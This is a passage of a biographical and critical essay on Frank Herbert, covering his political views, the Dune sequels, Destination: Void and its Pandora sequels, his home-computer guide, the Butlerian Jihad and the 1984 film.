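Herbert had worked for several Republican candidates in the 1950s, and he still sounded like a Republican on economics. Touponce reports that he opposed managed economies because they need large bureaucracies, which he considered perfect for hiding and prolonging mistakes. He preferred capitalism because he thought its excesses eventually make it break down, and people can then adjust it.

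His other views fitted the party less well. He believed that all corporations and governments lie. By the late 1960s he actively opposed the Vietnam War and nuclear power, according to Lewis, and was doing publicity for the World Without War Council, a peace organisation. He sat on its national council from 1970 to 1973 and on its Seattle council until he died.

Herbert's suspicion of anyone who promised certainty connected these opinions. In December 1973 he published "Listening to the Left Hand" in *Harper's*, an essay whose subtitle warns of "the dangers of wishing for absolutes in a relativistic universe", according to The Augustry's *Frank Herbert and Proto-complexity*. He had made a similar argument to Turner two months earlier, when he called the idea of absolute control a hang-up of Western culture. His example was the Blue Angels, the US Navy's display pilots, whose documentary he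 was scripting. They flew jets straight at each other and passed three feet apart. The pilots believed they were controlling the aircraft, but Herbert thought their training had made the aircraft control them just as much.

He applied the same reasoning to policy in his interview with MacKenzie. He opposed nuclear reactors largely because they would need perfect protection from attack, and no guard, programmer or janitor is perfectly trustworthy. On drugs, he argued that the police can never seize the whole supply, so each seizure raises the price of the rest. Addicts then commit more crimes to pay for their drugs and recruit new addicts as customers, he said, and enforcement agencies use the crime to justify themselves. He wanted addicts to get heroin free or for 50 cents at a drugstore. The argument about prices is serious, but he gave no source for his claim that the system created three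 quarters of new addicts.

*Whipping Star* (1970) turns this distrust into comedy. In its distant future, people with a compulsion to do good once removed nearly all delay from government, and ideas became law within an hour. Society then set up a Bureau of Sabotage to slow government down. The hero, Bureau agent Jorj X. McKie, has to stop a rich woman from having an alien whipped to death under a legal contract, because its death would kill everyone who has ever used its species' instant-travel doors. Herbert feared slow government less than one efficient enough to carry out its mistakes before anyone could object.

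He later made a serious proposal that was almost as drastic. According to HistoryLink, by the early 1980s he had designed a system with no House or Senate, in which citizens could overturn bureaucrats' decisions.

Herbert set science fiction aside for *Soul Catcher* (1972), which he researched in 1969 and 1970. A Native American student in Washington State kidnaps the young son of a government official and plans to kill the innocent boy in return for the innocents his own people have lost. The student comes to believe that a spirit has chosen him for the task. As in the *Dune* novels, a man with a real grievance becomes dangerous once he accepts a sacred role.

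### The argument against superheroes

Herbert argued that even a good leader could be dangerous. A hero who never made a mistake would still create institutions, such as an army, a church or a government, that ordinary people would eventually have to run, and those people would make mistakes. By then his followers would be so used to letting him decide for them that they would be unable to correct those mistakes. Herbert thought the "wild oscillations" that followed could destroy a society.

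Real heroes are fallible too, and Herbert told MacKenzie that the trouble with them is that "we don't question their decisions". He mentioned John F. Kennedy, some of whose actions were only then becoming public. Touponce says General George Patton was another of his favourite examples. Kennedy and Patton can illustrate only the weaker claim, that people excuse leaders they admire. Herbert had to invent a faultless leader to test the stronger claim, because history offers none.

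He also blamed the followers. In *Dune*, Paul does little at first to encourage the Fremen's belief in him. He happens to adjust his stillsuit correctly the first time he wears one, and later he weeps for a man he has killed, which astonishes people who never waste water. Each time, the Fremen whisper that he may be the one they are waiting for. Paul eventually realises that Stilgar, a Fremen leader, has changed from a friend into a worshipper. Herbert wrote that "the arrogant are, in part, created by the meek". He thought people fall naturally into feudal arrangements because they find it a relief to let someone else decide.

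### *Dune Messiah*

Herbert told Turner that he planned *Dune Messiah* (1969) as a pivot between *Dune* and a third book. The novel takes place twelve years after Paul becomes emperor. His armies have reached ten thousand worlds, millions of pilgrims come to Arrakis, and a priesthood has turned his teachings into a rigid creed. Paul dislikes what his government has become but finds that it returns to its old forms whenever he stops pushing for change. The head of his own church joins the conspiracy against him because priests can manage a martyr more easily than a living prophet who scorns them.

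Paul's real trouble is his gift of seeing the future. Herbert had explained the danger in a 1963 letter to Campbell, which O'Reilly quotes. He compared the prophet to a man in a tiny boat on a stormy sea. From the top of a wave the man can see many other crests but not the troughs between them, and his looking disturbs the water. If he prefers order, he will keep acting to bring about the future he wants, and each choice will close off others until only one course is left.

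An attack blinds Paul, but he can still walk down a street and greet his men by name because he has foreseen every step. He has also foreseen that Chani, the woman he loves, will die in childbirth, and he can't prevent it. When his visions run out, he follows the Fremen custom for the blind and walks into the desert alone. Campbell had wanted a weaker Paul to leave room for conflict in the sequels, but Herbert made him stronger and drew the conflict from that strength.

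Campbell hated the result and refused the novel in August 1968, complaining that "Paul was a damn fool, and surely no demi-god". Brian Herbert, in his introduction to *Dune Messiah*, recalls that Campbell said his readers wanted heroes who did great things, not heroes with "clay feet". *Galaxy* ran the serial instead, and the satirical magazine *National Lampoon* named it "disappointment of the year". Reed, in *Dune Messiah (Dune Chronicles #2)*, quotes *Galaxy*'s description of the novel as "all that Dune was, and maybe a little bit more", but the magazine had an interest in praising a serial it ran.

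### An attractive hero

If *Dune* was a warning against heroes, the disappointed readers had some excuse for missing it. The novel has a brave, grieving boy to admire and a villain with no good qualities, and the boy wins.

Herbert replied in 1977 that he had made Paul and his family admirable on purpose. "I am showing you the superhero syndrome and your own participation in it," he wrote. By this account, readers who cheer Paul on to the throne behave like the Fremen, and they learn something about themselves when they see the results. They would have learned nothing from a wicked messiah, because they would not have followed him. Herbert also pointed out that the Atreides treat common people as arrogantly as their enemies do.

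Herbert gave this answer twelve years after the book came out, so it could be hindsight. But he had made a similar point to McNelly in February 1969, before *Dune Messiah* appeared, saying that the end of *Dune* was deliberate "high camp", with a complicated man fighting a stick figure who stands for absolute evil. McNelly, who taught the novel at a university, replied that he hadn't thought of it that way. Gerald Jonas of the *New York Times*, quoted in Contemporary Authors, praised the series for its seriousness and found "not a trace of irony" in it.

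Herbert probably intended the warning from the start, but if a professor and a professional critic could both miss the irony, *Dune* does not convey it reliably without the sequels.

### *Children of Dune*

*Children of Dune* (1976) begins about nine years after Paul's disappearance, with his sister Alia ruling as regent. She was born with the memories of all her ancestors, and one of them, the dead Baron Harkonnen, has taken possession of her. The plan to make Arrakis green has succeeded so well that it is killing the worms. Paul returns from the desert as a blind preacher to denounce the church founded in his name, and one of its priests kills him.

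Paul's young son Leto takes the course his father refused. He lets sandtrout, the young of the sandworms, cover his body like a second skin. They make him immensely strong, and within a few months he wrecks enough of the water system to start turning the planet back to desert. Then he takes the throne, intending to rule for thousands of years while he slowly becomes a worm. People want peace and certainty from their rulers, and he plans to give them so much of both that their descendants never ask for them again, because he believes humanity will die out otherwise. Herbert told O'Reilly that a world without danger would lower people's consciousness, and that they would have to learn this "in their bones".

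This ending is hard to reconcile with Herbert's argument against superheroes, because the cure is Leto, a superhero who is stronger than Paul and sees further ahead. In the last pages, Herbert wants the reader to pity Leto for his sacrifice. O'Reilly finds Leto's plan too monstrous for good intentions to excuse. He also complains that Herbert makes Leto look greater by belittling Paul, whose noble walk into the desert now looks like cowardice.

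Herbert did leave room for doubt. When the preacher asks whether his way is any better than Paul's, Leto answers, "Not one whit better. Worse perhaps." Leto also gives a rival the official job of opposing him. Decades later, in Boing Boing's *Tim O'Reilly on Dune* (2002), O'Reilly still says that Herbert may have meant Leto to be the better leader, but he isn't sure Herbert was right.

### The best-seller

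*Dune* had been spreading by word of mouth for years, especially among students, and the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas popular in the counterculture, had recommended it. When *Analog*, now under another editor, serialised *Children of Dune* in early 1976, the magazine sold out. According to Great Books Guy's *Book Review Children of Dune 1976 by Frank Herbert* (2024), which draws on Brian Herbert, someone at the publisher, Putnam, had to persuade the management to print more of the hardback, which sold better than any previous science fiction hardback. The novel was also nominated for a Hugo.

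At 55, Herbert went on his first big book tour, visiting 21 cities in about a month and appearing on NBC's *Today* show with two other science fiction writers, Frederik Pohl and Lester del Rey. By 1977 the three *Dune* books had sold 8 million copies, according to HistoryLink. When MacKenzie visited the farm that January and asked whether the trilogy was complete, Herbert said he had thought so, but people were pressing him for more. He said he would write another only if he had a good enough story, and he was thinking about Leto 3,500 years later.

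## The later Dune novels, the collaborations and his writing about machines, 1965–1986

Before he wrote the fourth *Dune* book, Herbert published a novel about a computer that demands worship and a manual for people who wanted a home computer. Both books dealt with computers, a subject he had left in the background of *Dune* in 1965.

### The Butlerian Jihad

The Butlerian Jihad was the ancient revolt that left Paul Atreides's world without computers. Early in *Dune*, a Bene Gesserit Reverend Mother tells him that people once turned their thinking over to machines, hoping this would set them free, but that it instead "permitted other men with machines to enslave them". Herbert's glossary defines the Jihad as a 93-year crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". Its chief commandment was "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

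The Reverend Mother thinks the revolt did people good because it "took away a crutch". Schools opened to train human abilities. One produced the Bene Gesserit, and another produced the guild that controls space travel. People called Mentats learned to do the work of computers in their heads.

Herbert wrote very little about what the machines had done. *Dune notes*, a web page of annotated passages from the series, points out that the characters who discuss the Jihad never mention machines massacring people. In *Children of Dune*, Leto relives a sermon from the time through his ancestral memory, and the preacher complains that machines cannot set guidelines for humans. His aunt Alia has ancestral memories too, yet she wishes for a compliant machine to replace her human adviser, which would be strange if machines had nearly exterminated her ancestors.

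Herbert's main complaint was about people who stopped thinking for themselves and so fell under the power of whoever owned the machines. He made much the same complaint about superheroes. Some of the machines in his fiction may also have acted on their own, since the glossary mentions "conscious robots".

### *Destination: Void*

In *Destination: Void*, people must build a thinking machine to survive. *Galaxy* printed the story in August 1965 as "Do I Wake or Dream?", and the book followed in 1966.

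A starship is carrying 3,000 frozen colonists to the star Tau Ceti. Human brains, taken from deformed infants and wired into the ship, were supposed to run it, but three in a row have gone mad and died. Accidents have killed half the crew of six. The survivors wake one more person and fly the ship by hand, which is too much for four people. They can slow down and let their descendants finish the journey, or give the ship's computer a mind.

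Bickel, the engineer, gradually works out that the planners arranged all this. Researchers at a base on the moon had tried to create an artificial consciousness but kept drifting away from the problem, as if they were afraid of it. So the planners gave the problem to people whose lives depended on solving it. Tau Ceti has no habitable planet, and the crew are clones of criminals, whom the planners regard as expendable. Flattery, the chaplain and psychiatrist, has known the truth from the start. He is under orders to blow up the ship if the new mind looks dangerous.

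Herbert has Bickel build circuits that randomly block some of the computer's instructions, because an ordinary program needs a rule for every situation and nobody can foresee them all. Alone, these circuits would produce garbage, but the ship also has a device that repairs damaged radio messages by comparing 500 copies of a signal and assembling the most likely sentence. When Bickel connects the two, the computer begins to act on incomplete information, roughly as people make a continuous experience out of scattered sensations.

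He adds rhythms like those of the brain and tries to teach the computer guilt by giving it the chance to kill an animal embryo when it needs more data about death. Finally, he links his own brain to it, hoping to transfer whatever he has failed to understand. The computer announces that "the universe has no center" and shuts itself off.

Flattery decides that the crew have made something too dangerous and presses the destruct button. The prospect of its own death finally wakes the computer. O'Reilly connects this twist with Heidegger, whom Herbert had studied with the Slatterys and who defined man as the being who knows he will die. The computer carries the ship to Tau Ceti instantly, turns a raw planet there into a paradise, and tells the crew to decide "how you will worship Me".

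O'Reilly sees the computer as another false protector, like the captain in *The Dragon in the Sea* and the messiah in *Dune*. Bickel wanted someone to shield him from the unknown, and he passed that wish to the machine along with the rest of his mind. O'Reilly admires these ideas but finds the characters too alike, and he thinks two of them often speak only to stop the book from reading like a treatise. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the novel "clotted", and it is hard to read, but it is also Herbert's fullest attempt to think through how a mind might work.

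### Pandora, with Bill Ransom

Herbert revised *Destination: Void* in 1978 and continued the story with the poet Bill Ransom. In *The Jesus Incident* (1979), the computer, now called Ship, has replayed human history repeatedly because people keep misunderstanding what it meant by worship. Ship is tired of this and plans to destroy them, but as a last chance it settles a group on Pandora, a poisonous planet whose oceans contain an intelligent kelp. It also sends a young woman back in time to watch the crucifixion. She realises that the silent crowd is waiting for a miracle, and that people are torturing a man in the hope that a god will stop them.

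Most of the settlers try to conquer Pandora, and they destroy the kelp. A poet instead talks to the kelp and Ship without begging or resisting. He concludes that Ship only wanted people to "find our own humanity and live up to it". Ship then leaves, relieved to give up being a god. O'Reilly compares Ship to Leto in *Children of Dune*, who also becomes a god to cure people of needing one. He ranks the novel below Herbert's best because the plot seems contrived and contact with an alien rescues everyone.

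Herbert and Ransom's *The Lazarus Effect* (1983) takes place centuries later, when the kelp is coming back to life and the human survivors are divided into Mermen and Islanders, who have to reunite. By *The Ascension Factor* (1988), the god-machine has been gone for centuries, and a clone of Flattery rules Pandora and starves its people to pay for a new starship. A popular newscaster goes underground to broadcast the facts about the project, with a young woman whom the kelp raised and the public now treats as a god. Publishers Weekly's review calls the novel "a worthy sequel".

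It is much harder to establish who wrote what. In a 1980 interview, transcribed in The Augustry's *Frank Herbert Fullerton Archival Audio*, Herbert said that he and his architect worked well together because "we spark off each other", and he agreed when the interviewer remarked that he did the same with a poet. That suggests the two writers developed ideas in conversation, but it doesn't show how they divided the chapters. Ransom wrote the introduction to *The Ascension Factor*, according to Author Wars' bibliography *Bill Ransom*. Herbert died two years before that book appeared, so Ransom probably had more to do with its final text. A reviewer for Fantasy Literature regrets that the pair once had to rewrite in a hurry.

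### A guide to home computers

The "you" in the title of Herbert and Barnard's *Without Me You're Nothing* (1980) is the computer. Max Barnard was a computer professional who had designed Herbert's home system, according to Apple II Bits' *Without Me You're Nothing* (2018).

They mainly advised readers to buy a computer soon and learn to program it. Companies were already using computers against their customers, they wrote, for example by timing monthly bills to go out just before the last payment was recorded. Governments and businesses, they said, were trading in private information. They warned that anyone without a computer would soon be like a runner in the Indianapolis 500, and that the Bill of Rights would be "dead".

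The authors believed that an elite had made computers seem difficult in order to keep them to itself, so they tried to make everything simple. They renamed input "information", processing "switching", output "action" and memory "storage". They replaced the usual symbols in program diagrams with little pictures, a system they called PROGRAMAP and tried to patent. Their sample programs dealt with car maintenance and mortgage payments.

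They were particularly hostile to words that make a computer sound human. They wrote that a computer has no will and does not think, and that "computer error" is a lie people tell to avoid responsibility. They dismissed the fear that computer intelligence would one day defeat human intelligence: "That makes good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen." Herbert had written such fiction himself. Their evidence was that a computer switch has two connections while a branching in the brain can have 300,000, but this shows only that the computers of 1980 were unlike brains. Their dismissal has aged much worse than their predictions of navigation screens in cars, self-driving vehicles and news selected for each reader.

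Reviewers disagreed about the guide. *Publishers Weekly* praised it for demystifying the jargon, and Michael Fuhrmann's *Computer column* for the Canadian Press listed it among three books that might help beginners. The British edition infuriated the reviewer in Ansible's *The Home Computer Handbook*, who called it "a mess". He objected that programming, like writing, is easy to begin and hard to do well, and that it is dishonest to blame the difficulty on a conspiracy. He also found the advice on buying a machine too general to use. A later article in Time makes a similar complaint and notes that the guide described IBM as absent from the personal computer business, which the company soon entered and came to dominate. The guide was probably not much help as a manual and is more useful as a statement of Herbert's views on machines.

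### The guide and the Jihad

The guide and *Dune* describe the same danger. The Reverend Mother warns of people with machines ruling people without them, and Herbert and Barnard told their readers that this was already happening. In the novel, people destroy the machines in a holy war, whereas Herbert and Barnard argued that any ban would only drive computers underground and wanted everyone to have one.

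Herbert never presented the Jihad as a simple triumph. An appendix to *Dune* calls it "two generations of chaos", and a Bene Gesserit leader in one of the last novels recognises mob feeling as the force behind it. In *God Emperor of Dune*, published a year after the guide, Leto says the rebels targeted "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". He says people had let machines take over their sense of beauty and the selfhood from which they make "living judgments". Someone can have this attitude without owning a computer. Elsewhere in the series, an official pays lip service to the ban but prefers "statistics to individuals".

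The guide similarly warns that a computer's owner still has to judge the information it supplies. Herbert and Barnard describe running recordings of the Israeli and Egyptian leaders, Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat, through a device that detects stress in the voice. Sadat sounded calm whenever he spoke of wanting peace, while Begin sounded extremely tense. They tell readers not to conclude that Begin was lying, because he may have needed peace more or found it harder to speak English.

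The guide still contradicts *God Emperor of Dune* on automation. Herbert and Barnard promise that a computer will take over so many chores that "routine" will come to mean "automatic". In the novel, a character says such machines increase the number of things people can do without thinking, and warns, "Things we do without thinking—there's the real danger." Herbert could reply that watering the lawn is not a living judgment. But the guide also proposes letting a computer check contracts and test politicians' voting records against the owner's requirements, tasks in which it is much harder to separate chores from judgments.

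In his practical work on his farm, as in the guide, Herbert favoured technology that made people less dependent on large organisations. By 1980 he and his architect, John Ottenheimer, had spent more than four years developing a wind machine to heat and pump water. Herbert hoped to sell it within about two years and enjoyed the thought that Exxon had no idea what he was doing in his shop.

### *God Emperor of Dune*

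The last three *Dune* novels were hardback best-sellers. *God Emperor of Dune* (1981) takes place 3,500 years after *Children of Dune*. Leto, now almost entirely a sandworm, has enforced his peace by controlling the spice and preventing most people from travelling. He has also been breeding humans for a trait that hides them from prophecy. It appears in Siona, a young rebel who helps to kill him. After his death people flee in all directions, which is what he wanted.

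Before this, Herbert had mostly written about how followers suffer from a leader's mistakes. Here he asked how a whole species could become too scattered for any leader to ruin. He made the same argument in a 1980 interview, saying that humanity had all its eggs "in one basket" and needed to get off the planet and spread out. Atomic war did not worry him much because some people would survive it, but he thought a biological weapon might kill everyone. He estimated that starting work on one would cost around $25,000.

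He opposed world government for the same reason. It would be like driving a car whose wheels turned five minutes after the steering wheel did. Leto can see far enough ahead to avoid that problem, so he is the best case for a world ruler that Herbert could invent. Yet even Leto concludes that people must escape from him.

Leto shows Siona a vision of what would otherwise happen, in which the last humans hide in burrows while "seeking machines" close in on them. *Dune notes* connects this with the Ixians, a people who still build forbidden devices, and their attempts to make weapons that hunt and adapt by themselves. So Herbert did imagine machines exterminating humanity, but as a possible future that people would have brought on themselves.

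Leto spends much of the book lecturing people, a weakness that follows from the novel's design, because he knows nearly everything and nobody can stop him until he allows it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is more favourable, comparing this novel and the next to the long development section of a symphony, in which a composer reworks the opening themes in more and more elaborate forms.

### *Heretics of Dune* and *Chapterhouse: Dune*

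In *Heretics of Dune* (1984), set some 1,500 years after Leto's death, descendants of the people who fled come back. The most dangerous are the Honored Matres, women who enslave men through sex and kill whatever they cannot control. The Bene Gesserit, who have manipulated others throughout the series, are now the closest to heroes. At the end the Honored Matres burn Arrakis to a cinder. The Bene Gesserit leader had intended this because she believed the worms there still held humanity to the future Leto had foreseen, though the Bene Gesserit save one worm.

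This adds a serious objection to Leto's plan. Scattering people makes them harder to wipe out, but nobody can choose what they turn into. Herbert had tried a smaller version of this idea in *The Dosadi Experiment*, his late-1970s sequel to *Whipping Star*. Experimenters lock 89 million people into a city on a poisonous planet, and far more crowd the land outside it. The survivors become so good at seeing through others and using power that they outwit the experimenters and escape into the wider universe.

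*Dune notes* criticises Herbert's handling of the Tleilaxu, a people who specialise in genetic engineering. In *Dune Messiah* they are more cynical than the Bene Gesserit, but in the later books they suddenly turn out to be religious fanatics. Readers can assume the Tleilaxu had always kept their fanaticism secret, but Herbert did little to prepare for the change.

In *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), the Honored Matres are hunting down the Bene Gesserit, who are turning their own planet into a desert so that sandworms can live there. Odrade, the Bene Gesserit leader, arranges for Murbella, a captured Honored Matre whom the Bene Gesserit have trained, to take command of both groups, rather than surrendering or trying to exterminate the enemy. Odrade likes the idea of jazz because no two performances are the same and the players respond to one another, and she approaches her enemies the same way.

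Herbert also revised the saying that power corrupts. In an interview promoting the film of *Dune*, The Augustry's *Frank Herbert Waldenbooks Tape Interview (with David Lynch)*, he said that power does not so much corrupt people as attract "the corruptible". A similar line appears in *Chapterhouse*. If he was right, replacing a bad ruler will not help for long, because the job will attract another. The Bene Gesserit respond by training and watching their leaders for life, but Herbert never explains how a society without their unusual powers could do that.

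The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says *Chapterhouse* may feel like a long coda that revisits old material. It still concludes that the six books together "almost fully justified" Herbert's decision to extend the story, which it also calls astute marketing.

Beverly Herbert died while he was writing *Chapterhouse*, and he ended the book with a three-page tribute to her. Their son Brian told January Magazine that she listened to everything his father read aloud and told him what to cut and what didn't work.

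### The 1984 film

Herbert had written his own screenplay for *Dune*, which he called awful. It was too long, and he was too close to the book to think in pictures. The producer, Dino De Laurentiis, then hired David Lynch, who had never heard of *Dune* and thought De Laurentiis had said "June". Lynch wrote seven drafts. Herbert read almost all of them and answered questions, but let Lynch interpret the book as he liked. He recalled objecting only once, when the film-makers planned to spare a character who dies in the novel, and they gave way.

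Herbert, who was helping to promote Lynch's film, called it "a visual feast" and said that it ended essentially as the book does. But in its last scene Paul makes rain fall on Arrakis, which turns him into the real miracle-worker that Herbert had argued against in three novels. Lynch had already begun a script for a sequel, but the first film did badly at the box office and he never made the second.

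### The last book and the unwritten ones

Herbert's last novel was *Man of Two Worlds* (1986), a comedy he wrote with Brian. In it, aliens tell stories that become real worlds, including Earth, and one of the aliens comes to share a body with a rich and selfish human. Herbert died on February 11, 1986.

Herbert ended *Chapterhouse* on a cliffhanger, with some of the main characters fleeing in a ship and a mysterious old couple watching them. He intended to write a seventh book. McNelly said he and Herbert had also planned a prequel about the Butlerian Jihad, with an agreed outline and a finished first chapter, though McNelly had no written notes from Herbert about it.

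Brian Herbert avoided continuing the series for about ten years, partly because the tribute to his mother seemed a fitting end. He later said the notes for the seventh book had turned up in a safe-deposit box. Fans quoted in *Dune notes* question how closely he and his co-author, Kevin J. Anderson, followed them. In *Chapterhouse* the old couple appear to be highly developed Face Dancers, the Tleilaxu's shape-changing servants, but in the continuation they are Omnius and Erasmus, two thinking machines.

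Brian Herbert and Anderson have published a long series of prequels and sequels, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls routine. In their books, the Jihad is a war of survival against Omnius, a machine that has enslaved humanity and tries to destroy it, whereas Frank Herbert wrote of people who had chosen to hand their thinking over to machines. Denis Villeneuve's film *Dune: Part Three*, due in December 2026, is based on Frank Herbert's own sequel, *Dune Messiah*.
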